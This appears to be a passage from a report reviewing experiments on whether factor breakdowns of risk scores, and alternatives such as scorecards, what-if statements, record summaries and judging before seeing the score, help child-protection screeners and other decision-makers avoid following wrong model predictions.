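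How people check a score is better evidence of their bias than how much they trust it. Workers in Douglas County looked for faults only in scores they disagreed with. Workers who do this will reject some good scores and miss errors in scores they agree with, even if they understand the breakdown well.

Setting a score aside makes most sense when the worker has information about the case that the model lacks, such as a recent bruise. In the neighbours' feud described by the Allegheny screener, the screener would have good reason to discount the referrals line if they knew that all four of this mother's referrals came from one hostile neighbour. Knowing only that feuding neighbours often make reports isn't enough, because the past cases the model was trained on included such reports too. The weight it gives to a fourth referral therefore already allows for them on average.

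A breakdown can show whether the model has already counted a fact that a worker thinks should change the score. Suppose a worker thinks the father's earlier referrals should make a score higher. If the breakdown lists them at +6, the worker needs a further reason to rate the risk higher than the score does. If the breakdown doesn't mention the father, the worker should find out whether the model had his records.

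Agreement between the officer and the system can also mislead. The 84% figure holds only if their mistakes are unrelated, and a model that has learned from the agency's past decisions may repeat the mistakes that staff tend to make. If the two always made the same mistakes, they would agree every time and still be right only 70% of the time. A breakdown may not expose the problem, because a screener who shares the courts' old view of temporary housing will see "temporary housing: +4" as confirmation.

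## Whether a breakdown improves decisions or only confidence

A breakdown is worth showing if people decide better with it than with the score alone. In the experiments below, researchers tested such explanations on fraud analysts, doctors and volunteers recruited online, but not on child-protection screeners. In several, the explanations made people more confident in a prediction, or more willing to follow it, without making them more accurate. The exceptions suggest when a breakdown could help.

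### Score alone against score with breakdown

A researcher can isolate the effect of a breakdown by having people decide some cases with the score alone and similar cases with the score and the breakdown, while keeping everything else the same. The researcher then needs to measure how many decisions were right, how confident people felt, and what they did when the score was wrong.

Overall accuracy does not answer the last question. In the invented example below, reviewers decide 100 cases with the help of a model that is correct on 80 of them.

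| | Score alone | Breakdown that makes reviewers follow more scores | Breakdown that helps reviewers spot wrong scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right scores followed (out of 80) | 72 | 76 | 76 |
| Wrong scores followed (out of 20) | 12 | 16 | 8 |
| Correct decisions (out of 100) | 80 | 80 | 88 |

With the breakdown in the middle column, accuracy stays at 80%, but reviewers follow 16 of the 20 wrong scores instead of 12. A researcher who measured only accuracy would report that this breakdown made no difference.

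Comparing people who have both a score and a breakdown with people who have neither can't show what the breakdown added. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, criticise an early test of SHAP for this reason. Five anaesthetists had to predict which patients would run low on oxygen during surgery. Given one patient who did and one who didn't, they rated the right patient as higher risk 66% of the time unaided and 78% of the time with the model's score and SHAP contributions. The model alone was right 81% of the time, so the score could account for the whole improvement.

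The anaesthetists' figures come from a table in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which lists eight studies where explanations seemed to help. In all eight, the model alone would have done better than the people working with it. Anything that persuades people to follow such a model more often will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them judge individual predictions.

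### The 2026 audit

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether breakdowns improve decisions by comparing reviews with and without them, using breakdowns much like the ones an agency might show. Their 37 participants made 3,735 reviews of cases about maternal health, credit, income and card fraud. Each screen showed a risk score, how it ranked among other cases, and the case's data. Most also had a bar chart of the four largest contributions, with short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". The researchers randomly varied which of eight Shapley versions produced the chart, and used cases with no breakdown as a control. Participants marked each case as "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

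The table gives the results for five of the eight versions as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means higher odds than with no breakdown for accuracy and confidence, and higher odds than with the average breakdown for clarity.

| How the software filled in absent factors | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| With zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| With averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| From real cases (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
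| From real cases, one factor at a time | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| From similar cases (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |

No version of the breakdown reliably changed accuracy. The conditional version raised confidence the most, with an odds ratio of 1.58. At that ratio, a reviewer with a 50% chance of reporting strong confidence without a breakdown would have about a 61% chance with one, and a 20% chance would rise to about 28%.

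All eight odds ratios for confidence were above 1, but some of the increases were small enough to be chance, including the 1.11 for the marginal version. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' statement that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence" is therefore slightly too strong. An agency that chooses the marginal version, which is the better default for caseworkers anyway, may avoid much of the rise in confidence.

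The accuracy result is also imprecise. For the conditional version, the standard error implies that the true odds ratio plausibly lies between about 0.68 and 1.44. If reviewers were right 80% of the time without a breakdown, they could be right 73% to 85% of the time with one. The study could easily have failed to detect a five-point change in either direction, which would be large enough to matter to an agency.

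Only five of the participants were professional fraud analysts, and many of the others knew a lot about machine learning. Screeners know less about models and more about their cases. Five of the seven researchers work for Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. The result reflects poorly on a common feature of fraud-detection software, so their affiliation is no obvious reason to doubt it. But Feedzai staff also worked on both of the earlier fraud studies described below, so the three studies are not independent tests.

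The researchers conclude that breakdowns create "a severe risk of automation bias", or overreliance. Their results don't establish this, because the researchers don't report how often participants followed wrong scores with and without a breakdown. Participants may have followed more right scores and more wrong ones, as in the middle column of the invented example. Or they may have made the same decisions with more confidence. Greater confidence can even be an improvement for someone who is less sure than they should be, such as a person who is right 80% of the time but usually reports weak confidence.

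More worryingly, participants in the same study were less accurate the further the model's score was from the truth (odds ratio 0.19), but their confidence fell much less (odds ratio 0.80). This could be because people followed bad scores without noticing, or because those cases were misleading to everyone. The published results can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

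Feedzai researchers had first tested breakdowns on professionals several years earlier, in *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021). They asked three fraud analysts to accept or decline online purchases that were hard for a retailer's model to classify. The analysts first saw only the purchase data, then also the model's score, and finally also the six largest contributions to that score. Half of the purchases were fraudulent, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

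| What the analysts saw | Purchases | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 60 seconds |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 45 seconds |
| Data, score and SHAP contributions | 300 | 59.7% | 46 seconds |

Two other methods of calculating contributions gave accuracies of 56.5% and 58.6%. Accuracy was higher with all three methods than with the score alone, by up to 9 points. This is the most encouraging result for breakdowns in a professional risk task, but none of the gains was statistically significant. The fixed order of the stages is another problem, because the analysts had had more practice by the third.

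Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and made it more realistic. They kept the true fraud rate of 15%, used 500 purchases for each condition and let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague. They also measured how much of the possible revenue the retailer would lose through wrong decisions, because an analyst who approved every purchase would have been right 85% of the time and caught no fraud.

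To test whether the content of a breakdown mattered, the researchers added two kinds of fake breakdowns. One kind listed factors picked at random, and the other listed irrelevant details, such as the seconds in a purchase's timestamp.

| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Revenue lost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 seconds |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 seconds |
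| With SHAP contributions | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 seconds |
| With random factors | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 seconds |
| With irrelevant factors | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 seconds |

The score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Their times include a ten-minute penalty for each case they passed on. Adding SHAP contributions to the score slowed them down (p = 0.01) without improving accuracy or revenue, so the promising 9-point difference from the first experiment did not reappear. The analysts caught 38% of the frauds with SHAP and 49% with the score alone, but each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the drop could easily be chance.

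The results for confidence were different. Analysts were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, and 33% and 36% with the other two methods. The increase with SHAP was too small to be clear, but the other two were statistically significant. Practice probably doesn't explain those two increases, because confidence fell back to about what it was with the score alone when the analysts saw the fake factors at the end of the experiment.

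The analysts also rated the information on those screens as much worse, so they could evidently tell that the factors were useless. Yet their decisions were about as good as with genuine contributions. The simplest explanation is that they mostly ignored the factors, real or fake, and decided from the purchase data and the score. In interviews, they said the genuine contributions had helped them see where to look, but they wanted more context, such as how the listed factors compared with their own past decisions.

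### When the prediction is wrong

A study can test whether reasons help people resist a bad prediction only if it includes bad predictions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) included them in a series of experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats. Everyone saw the same flats and the same predictions from a linear model. Some also saw the model's coefficients, which showed how the number of bathrooms, the floor area and sometimes six other facts added up to the predicted price. These displays resembled a factor breakdown, though they started from a fixed amount instead of the price of an average flat.

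The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first experiment, people who could see the coefficients, including the one that caused the error, were less likely to correct this price than people who saw only the prediction (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the flat's unusual number of bathrooms. In a later experiment, they showed some participants a note pointing out that the flat was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients essentially disappeared. In another, participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who then saw the coefficients corrected its mistakes better than those who saw them in the first two experiments. Both results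 fit this explanation and suggest that showing reasons does less harm once people have looked properly at the case.

People who saw a model with only two factors were much better than the other participants at predicting what it would do, but on ordinary flats they followed it no more closely than people who saw an eight-factor model without its coefficients.

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks where the model was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from law-school entrance tests. The comparison group saw the model's answer and confidence level. Other groups also saw highlighted words in the reviews or short written arguments for an answer.

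On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. Adding the simplest explanations, which supported only the model's answer, gave 88%, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.24). The explanations had larger effects that depended on whether the model was right. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, they made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much like the middle column of the invented example.

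The book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong about a review, explanations improved people's accuracy by about 5%. Most of the model's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing these obvious errors taught participants to rely on the model less. The researchers also showed participants the argument for the other answer whenever the model was unsure. Participants then agreed with these predictions less often, but they were no more accurate overall.

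Professional training doesn't seem to solve the problem. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave hospital clinicians nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. The explanations were images showing which parts of a chest X-ray had influenced the model. For some cases, the researchers used models they had deliberately biased. The table shows how much the clinicians' accuracy changed from its level without AI.

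| | Predictions alone | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Explanations were associated with slightly better results in both rows, but the improvement with biased models could be chance, and most of the damage remained. When a model was biased by a patient's age, the explanation images highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Clinicians could see this evidence of the fault but still did much worse than with no AI.

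### Where people look

Eye tracking may help to explain why people miss visible faults. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, asked 12 ward managers and four nurses to accept or reject suggested changes to a shift plan while wearing eye-tracking glasses. The participants saw six suggestions with one-line reasons, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without.

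| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of viewing time on the suggestions | 19% | 24% |
| Share of viewing time on the shift plan | 71% | 64% |
| Suggestions accepted, out of six | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 5.7 | 5.8 |

Of the differences in viewing time, acceptance and confidence, only those in viewing time were statistically significant. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the reasons replaced independent checking, because people looked less at the plan their decision would change.

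That is possible, but extra text takes time to read, so the suggestions would have gained some share of viewing time anyway. The average time people spent on the plan fell from 124 seconds to 104, but the researchers don't treat that drop as reliable. They also didn't test whether people accepted good suggestions and rejected bad ones. Someone who understood a suggestion sooner could have checked the plan just as well in less time.

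The risk is more serious in child protection, where the case file may contain facts that the breakdown leaves out. A team that spends a minute of a ten-minute review reading contributions has a minute less for the caller's account. A researcher could test whether that matters by hiding an important detail in the file and comparing how many teams find it with and without a breakdown.

### Results in favour of explanations

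Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, showed that explanations can help people reject wrong advice. In five experiments with 731 participants, people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In hard mazes, people who saw the AI's suggested route followed fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the suggested exit. The route made the answer easier to check, because tracing a marked route is much quicker than solving a hard maze.

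In easy mazes the route made little difference, since people could find the exit themselves. People relied more on wrong answers when the explanations were harder to follow, and less when more money was at stake. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and that many earlier explanations failed because they didn't make checking easier.

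Mazes are an unusually favourable test of explanations because anyone can see whether a route is blocked. A screener can't check in the same way whether "a parent was in foster care as a child" should add 3 points.

Some medical studies have also had good results. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, doctors who were not specialists in the task gained considerably from correct, explained advice. The explanations had no strong effect on their confidence, so these doctors seem to have improved without becoming much more confident, the reverse of what happened to the fraud analysts. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explained advice made clinicians more accurate at diagnosing throat infections remotely.

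The throat study used only correct advice, as its researchers acknowledge, so an explanation that led people to accept every suggestion would have looked ideal. The X-ray result supports a more limited claim, that reasons can help less experienced people accept correct advice. This would be valuable in an office where new staff ignore accurate scores, but the agency would still need to know how the same staff respond to inaccurate ones.

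The wording of the reasons also affects whether clinicians accept the advice. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) compared a prediction alone, with a SHAP chart, and with both a SHAP chart and an explanation in clinical terms. Clinicians accepted the advice most readily when they had the clinical explanation. This is good evidence that a chart of contributions isn't enough on its own, even for highly educated readers. It doesn't show that decisions improved, because accepting advice helps only when the advice is good.

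### The average across studies

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly from decision-making tasks. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI to begin with, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

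Whether the AI provided an explanation made no significant difference across the 106 experiments. This is useful as a general expectation, but it averages over highlighted words, images, lists of factors and many other designs, so a few kinds of explanation could help even if most do not. Most of the experiments were also not designed to test explanations, so the comparison is partly between studies that differ in other ways.

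More recent work on medical images supports the same conclusion. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced it. The last increase, 0.8 points, was too small to distinguish from chance. Someone who compared only the first and last figures would credit the explanation with a 6-point gain, although 5.2 points of it came from the prediction.

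An agency that already shows a score can reasonably start by assuming that adding a breakdown will change the accuracy of staff decisions little. The breakdown may make staff more confident. It could also lead them to follow wrong scores more often, although the evidence for that comes mostly from tasks and explanations unlike theirs.

### When a breakdown could help

The effort that checking takes explains several of these results. The fraud analysts could already see the purchase data, and reading six contributions added to their work. The marked route in a hard maze saved people work. A breakdown can do the same when it takes someone straight to a record they would otherwise have to search for.

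Suppose one score in 20 is wrong because of an error in the records, and a screener can find the error in two minutes by comparing the breakdown with the file. An office that makes 80 decisions a day would spend 160 minutes on these checks and catch four errors, or one every 40 minutes. That seems worthwhile if a child's safety is at stake. If each check took ten minutes, it would take all the time some teams have for a referral, and few would do it.

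Checking is worthwhile only if the breakdown makes the error visible, which is more likely for a mistake in a family's record than for a mistake in the model. People may still miss a visible error if they have to realise for themselves that it is one. They had to do so with Jabbour and colleagues' images, which highlighted the wrong parts of the X-ray, and with the coefficients in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments, which included the excessive value for bathrooms. An error is much easier to recognise when it contradicts something the reader has just learned, such as when the breakdown lists "no siblings on record" but the caller has mentioned a brother.

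Information that the reader has and the model lacks also matters. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the fraud model was picking up the same signals as the analysts, which would leave the analysts little to add. Child-protection screeners can add the caller's account, and a breakdown that lists what the model leaves out could remind them to use it.

But the same knowledge already helps screeners who have no breakdown. When Allegheny County's software fed the wrong inputs into its model, staff overrode many of the faulty scores without seeing any explanation of those scores. A breakdown is worth adding only if it helps staff catch errors they would otherwise miss, without distracting them from the ones they already catch. Errors will be hardest to catch in scores that staff agree with, and nobody in the Douglas County transcripts questioned those scores.

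## Other ways to support the same decision

An agency can give its staff other aids instead of a factor breakdown or alongside one. The invented case below shows how six of these aids differ.

A neighbour calls about a bruise on a ten-month-old girl's cheek. The mother has told the neighbour that the baby fell against a table, and the screening team can't agree whether to believe her. The agency's records show that the father was in foster care as a child, that an uncle has an active court case and that the family has two earlier referrals. The uncle's case ended last month, but nobody has updated the record. The model estimates a 15% chance of removal within two years, compared with 8% for the average referred child. At 15% or more, the team needs a supervisor's approval to screen a child out.

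### A points-based scorecard

A scorecard is a risk model short enough to print on a card. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) describes how people use such models by adding, subtracting and multiplying a few small numbers, without a calculator. Doctors estimate stroke risk this way with a scorecard called CHADS₂. A card for the baby might look like this:

| Item | Points available | This child |
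|---|---|---|
| Under one year old | 3 | 3 |
| A parent was in foster care as a child | 2 | 2 |
| A family member has an active court case | 1 | 1 |
| Child has been in foster care | 3 | 0 |
| Three or more earlier referrals | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **11** | **6** |

The back of the card converts the total into a chance of removal: 7% for 4 points, 11% for 5, 15% for 6 and 21% for 7. The card is the whole model, and a worker with the records open could fill it in in about a minute.

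The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known advocate of such models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that an explanation of a black box, a model too complicated or too secret to follow, can't be completely faithful. If it were, the agency could use the explanation and wouldn't need the model. A simple model also makes it easier to see what is missing. On the baby's card, anyone can see that none of the five lines is about injuries. COMPAS, the reoffending tool, doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

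Short models also give staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, and Rudin notes that if staff mistype 1% of them, more than half of all assessments will contain an error. At the same rate, only about 5% of five-item cards would contain one. But each mistake on a short card matters more. For example, the uncle's out-of-date court case raises the baby's estimate from 11% to 15%.

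Rudin argues that a short model need not predict less well than a complex one when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age and past arrests, and reports that COMPAS was no more accurate than three rules using only age and past crimes. A better complex model than COMPAS might still beat those rules. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Predictive Scoring Systems* (2013), which Rudin co-wrote, found scorecards comparable in accuracy to several other kinds of model, including random forests. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020), which she also co-wrote, cites earlier studies of reoffending in which complex models had no clear advantage. *FasterRisk* (2022) presents a better way to build scorecards, but its comparisons are with other scorecard methods, so they don't show how much accuracy a scorecard loses compared with a more complex model.

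None of this evidence comes from child protection, where a five-item card might do worse than a regression like Douglas County's. An agency can find out by testing a card and a larger model on the same past cases. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin proposes that nobody use a black box for decisions that deeply affect lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate.

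A sceptic could object that a scorecard is itself a factor breakdown. Each line gives a factor and the amount it adds to the total, so staff can misread it in the same ways. A worker might think the baby will be safer once the uncle's case ends, or assume that a low total resolves the concern about the bruise.

Defenders reply that the arithmetic is exact and that anyone can check it by hand. A worker who knows that the uncle's case is over can cross out one point and read off 11%. The card has no hidden "41 smaller factors", and because it counts from zero, two earlier referrals add nothing instead of appearing as a puzzling −2. These are real advantages over a breakdown of a large model, but they don't answer the sceptic's main objection, because exact arithmetic doesn't stop a reader from mistaking a point for a cause. Staff who know the points can also adjust what they enter to get the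 total they want, as Allegheny County feared.

### What-if statements

A what-if statement, or counterfactual explanation, describes the smallest change to the record that would alter the result. For the baby, it might read: "If no family member had an active court case, this referral would not need a supervisor's approval to be screened out." The team can read this in seconds, and here it happens to include the entry that is wrong. If the mistake had been in the father's history, the statement would not have included it.

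Working out a what-if answer takes much longer than reading one. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of recommendations for groups, people took almost two minutes to work out the effect of a change and under a minute to predict the system's output.

A worker could easily mistake the statement for advice and conclude that the agency should deal with the uncle's court case. Sibyl's screeners had the same worry about their sandbox screen. Finding the "smallest" change also requires someone to decide how to compare a closed court case with a change in a child's age. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a study in which 20 people chose the what-if statements they preferred, and the closest change matched their choice only 64% of the time.

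Evidence is mixed on whether what-if explanations help people understand a model. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites one study in which they improved understanding but not confidence, and another in which they raised satisfaction and trust but not accuracy. In a loan experiment, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found that people understood what-if explanations less well than factor-based explanations.

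What-if statements may work better with a range than with a single value. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared no explanation, factor importance scores and both kinds of what-if statement. Only the statements with ranges clearly improved understanding compared with no explanation. For the baby, this would mean writing "at any age from one year upwards, the estimate would be 5%" instead of "if she were 14 months old". An agency that wants to use what-if statements should probably start with ranges.

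### Outcome rates for the score

An outcome rate shows what happened to earlier children with the same score. The baby's screen could show: "Of 400 children with 6 points, courts removed 60 within two years (15%, plausible range 12% to 19%)." If the agency had seen only 40 such children and courts had removed six, the rate would still be 15%, but the plausible range would be 7% to 29%. A message like this takes a few seconds to read and shows how many cases the rate is based on.

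The range describes uncertainty about the average risk for children with 6 points, but a worker may take it as applying to this baby and conclude that her risk could be as low as 12%. Her own risk could be well outside the range, especially as the model had no information about the bruise.

Leaving the rate out can mislead people too. Critics cited in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* argue that simple risk labels hide how uncertain the predictions are. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, give the example of RisCanvi, a tool that rates prisoners in Catalonia. Only 18% of those it rates as high risk reoffend, but officials don't see this figure when they use the tool. They disagree with its ratings 3.2% of the time.

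Showing the rate may not change this. Teams in both Colorado counties had such rates on screen but seem to have discussed only the score. *'He seems odd'* (2021) notes earlier research in which jurors gave little weight to statistical estimates of reoffending. An outcome rate is still worth including because it takes little effort to add and is accurate enough, but a supervisor may have to read it aloud before it affects a discussion.

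### A summary of the record

A summary gathers the relevant facts without saying how much any of them matters:

> The child is ten months old. There were two earlier referrals. One was for missed meals, and an investigation last year found no neglect. The other was an anonymous call about noise, which was screened out. The father was in foster care from age 9 to 14. The uncle has a court case listed as active, in an entry last updated eight months ago.

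This takes perhaps half a minute to read and could replace a much longer search. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, Allegheny workers can access hundreds of pieces of administrative data for a referral but find it hard to use them systematically. The date on the uncle's entry also gives the team a reason to check it, which "+2" would not.

The main risk is that staff will mistake the summary for the whole file. They may also give every fact in it the same weight, or assume someone included the father's childhood because it is a bad sign.

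If Grimon and Mills are right that a bare score helped by condensing a disorganised history, a good summary might help more directly. In the closest test, a study of medical emergencies called *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a summary alone did not make clinicians significantly more accurate than they were with no AI, but a summary with a recommendation did. The researchers suggest that clinicians used the summary to support what they already thought, while a conflicting recommendation made them reconsider. A team that has already decided to believe the mother could likewise use the closed investigation to support that decision.

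### Evidence for and against each option

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes that software should stop recommending answers and instead give evidence for and against whichever options the person is considering. He calls this evaluative AI. For the baby, the team might see:

| | Screen in | Screen out |
|---|---|---|
| For | A baby under one has a bruise on her face | Babies of this age do fall against furniture |
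| Against | Last year's investigation found no neglect | Nobody from the agency has seen the bruise |

Much of this comes from the call, so a risk model that uses only past records couldn't supply it. The model's contributions may not belong in the table, because a factor that makes removal more likely is not necessarily a reason to investigate. Staff would also tend to trust whichever column looked stronger.

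The most favourable test is in *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), in which 302 people judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Some saw a model's prediction with the evidence for it, while others saw evidence for and against all three prices but no prediction. Those who saw no prediction took no longer and made slightly better judgements. They agreed with the model on 53% of the houses it got wrong, compared with 74% for people who saw the prediction. However, they also disagreed with it more often when it was right (24% compared with 18%).

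The model was wrong about half of the houses, which favours any design that makes people rely on it less. If the model had been right 90% of the time and the rates of agreement had stayed the same, these two kinds of mistake would have added up to about 27 per 100 houses with evidence alone and 23 with a prediction. The evidence could also mislead people. In a follow-up with 95 new participants, everyone in the evidence group chose the wrong price for one house because the evidence favoured it.

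*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested something much closer to a factor breakdown. The study used SHAP to sort facts about a person into evidence for and against an above-average income, and 375 people estimated how likely such an income was. The evidence didn't make their estimates more accurate. People who could see it took 52 to 57 seconds per case, depending on the version, compared with 41 seconds for those with no help. When participants had to click to see the evidence, only 63% opened both sides every time.

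Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, again found no difference in accuracy, this time in a word puzzle with 290 people. People with evidence but no recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those with only a recommendation. Evidence alone had no clear effect on how ready people were to say that a theme was present, but recommendations made them readier. People without AI had been reluctant to say yes, so this shift was not necessarily for the worse, though Benk and Miller call it a hidden bias.

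Miller recommends the approach for important decisions that people make rarely and have time to explore. Screening is important, but screeners rarely have that kind of time. The method would suit the few referrals on which a team is stuck, such as this baby's. It is also still developing. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) sets out a long-term research agenda for giving it a formal foundation.

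### Judgement before score

An agency can also change the point at which staff see the score, while keeping the display the same. Each worker writes "screen in" or "screen out" and one reason before anyone opens the baby's score. This adds less than a minute. Researchers call prompts like this cognitive forcing because they make people think before they can accept an answer.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such prompts. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion or wait 30 seconds for it.

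| When the AI was wrong | Found the right ingredient | Followed the AI's wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| With one of the three prompts | 27% | 48% |
| No AI | 49% | – |

The prompts clearly reduced overreliance, but people still did much better on these meals with no AI. Across all the meals, the prompts made no difference to accuracy. There was no clear difference between the three prompts, so the study doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting. Some people who saw the suggestion immediately were also shown the AI's confidence level when it was low, and this made no clear difference either. On the full task, the prompts helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others, though both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient.

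Later tests show that people who judge a case correctly on their own can change their minds after seeing an AI's wrong assessment. Agudo and colleagues asked people in Spain to judge defendants from witness statements, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. In the case it got wrong, 66% of those who judged first reached the right verdict, compared with 37% of those who had already seen its assessment. But when the first group saw the assessment and had to confirm or change their verdicts, the share who were right fell to 43%.

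The benefit of judging first lasted in Yan's (2026) study of trainee teachers, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*. When the AI's advice was misleading, trainees who had judged first had about 1.9 times the odds of a correct final answer compared with those who had not. They had to choose a reason as well as a plan, which may have made them more willing to defend a sound judgement. When the advice was good, they did slightly worse, though this could be due to chance.

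The least encouraging result comes from a task more like child protection. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three prompts failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations.

Judging first can also make people dismiss a score that is right. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) found that psychologists trusted AI advice more, and accepted it more often, when it matched their own judgement. The same may have happened in Douglas County, where teams saw the score last. Showing the score first can instead pull people's judgements towards it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that AI predictions had this effect on pathologists, apparently more strongly under time pressure.

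A sensible compromise would be for workers to write down their own views, then open the score, and only then discuss the case. The score could still affect the decision, as it seems to have done in Grimon and Mills's trial, and the file would record each person's earlier view. If the written views and the score conflict, a supervisor who has seen neither could review the case. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) offers some support for keeping the judgements separate. Combining independent human and AI decisions worked better than giving people explained AI advice, except when the people were no more accurate than a coin flip. Nobody has tested this arrangement on a screening team.

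### Matching the aid to the need

No study has compared all six aids, so the ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above and on how each aid would work in the baby's case. For routine referrals, a dated summary and a written first view would probably give a team the most help for the least time.

| Aid | Spotting a data error | Settling disagreement | Recording reasons | Saving time |
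|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | Good: every entry is visible | Fair: the team can see what a correction would change | Good for the score, poor for the decision | Good |
| What-if statement | Good, but only for the entry it mentions | Poor | Poor | Good if software writes it |
| Outcome rate | Poor | Fair: it shows how much a score means | Fair | Good |
| Record summary | Good if entries have dates | Fair: everyone starts from the same facts | Good for the facts | Good: it replaces a search |
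| Evidence for and against | Fair | Good | Good | Poor |
| Judgement before score | Poor | Fair: it reveals disagreement early | Good: the reasons are the workers' own | Poor |

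## Testing a breakdown before and during use

An agency can't learn from published studies whether a factor breakdown will help its own staff, because that depends on the model, the screen and what the staff already know. It can find out by checking the numbers, testing whether staff understand them, comparing decisions on past cases and monitoring live use. The first two steps are cheap and may rule out a bad breakdown before the agency pays for the comparison on past cases.

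### Step 1: check the numbers

The developer can run three checks on about 1,000 past cases. In every case, the baseline and the contributions should add up to the score on the scale that staff will see. The developer should check the unrounded figures first and then those shown on screen, since rounding ten contributions to whole points can change their total by up to five points.

The sign of each contribution should also stay the same after a reasonable change of baseline, such as replacing last year's referrals with those from the year before. Suppose each earlier referral adds 0.3 to the log-odds, and the average number was 1.9 in one year and 2.1 in the other. A child with two earlier referrals gets +0.03 with the first average and −0.03 with the second. This reversal is harmless because both contributions are too small to appear on the screen. If a factor shown on the screen changes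 sign, it would be safer to describe it as "close to average".

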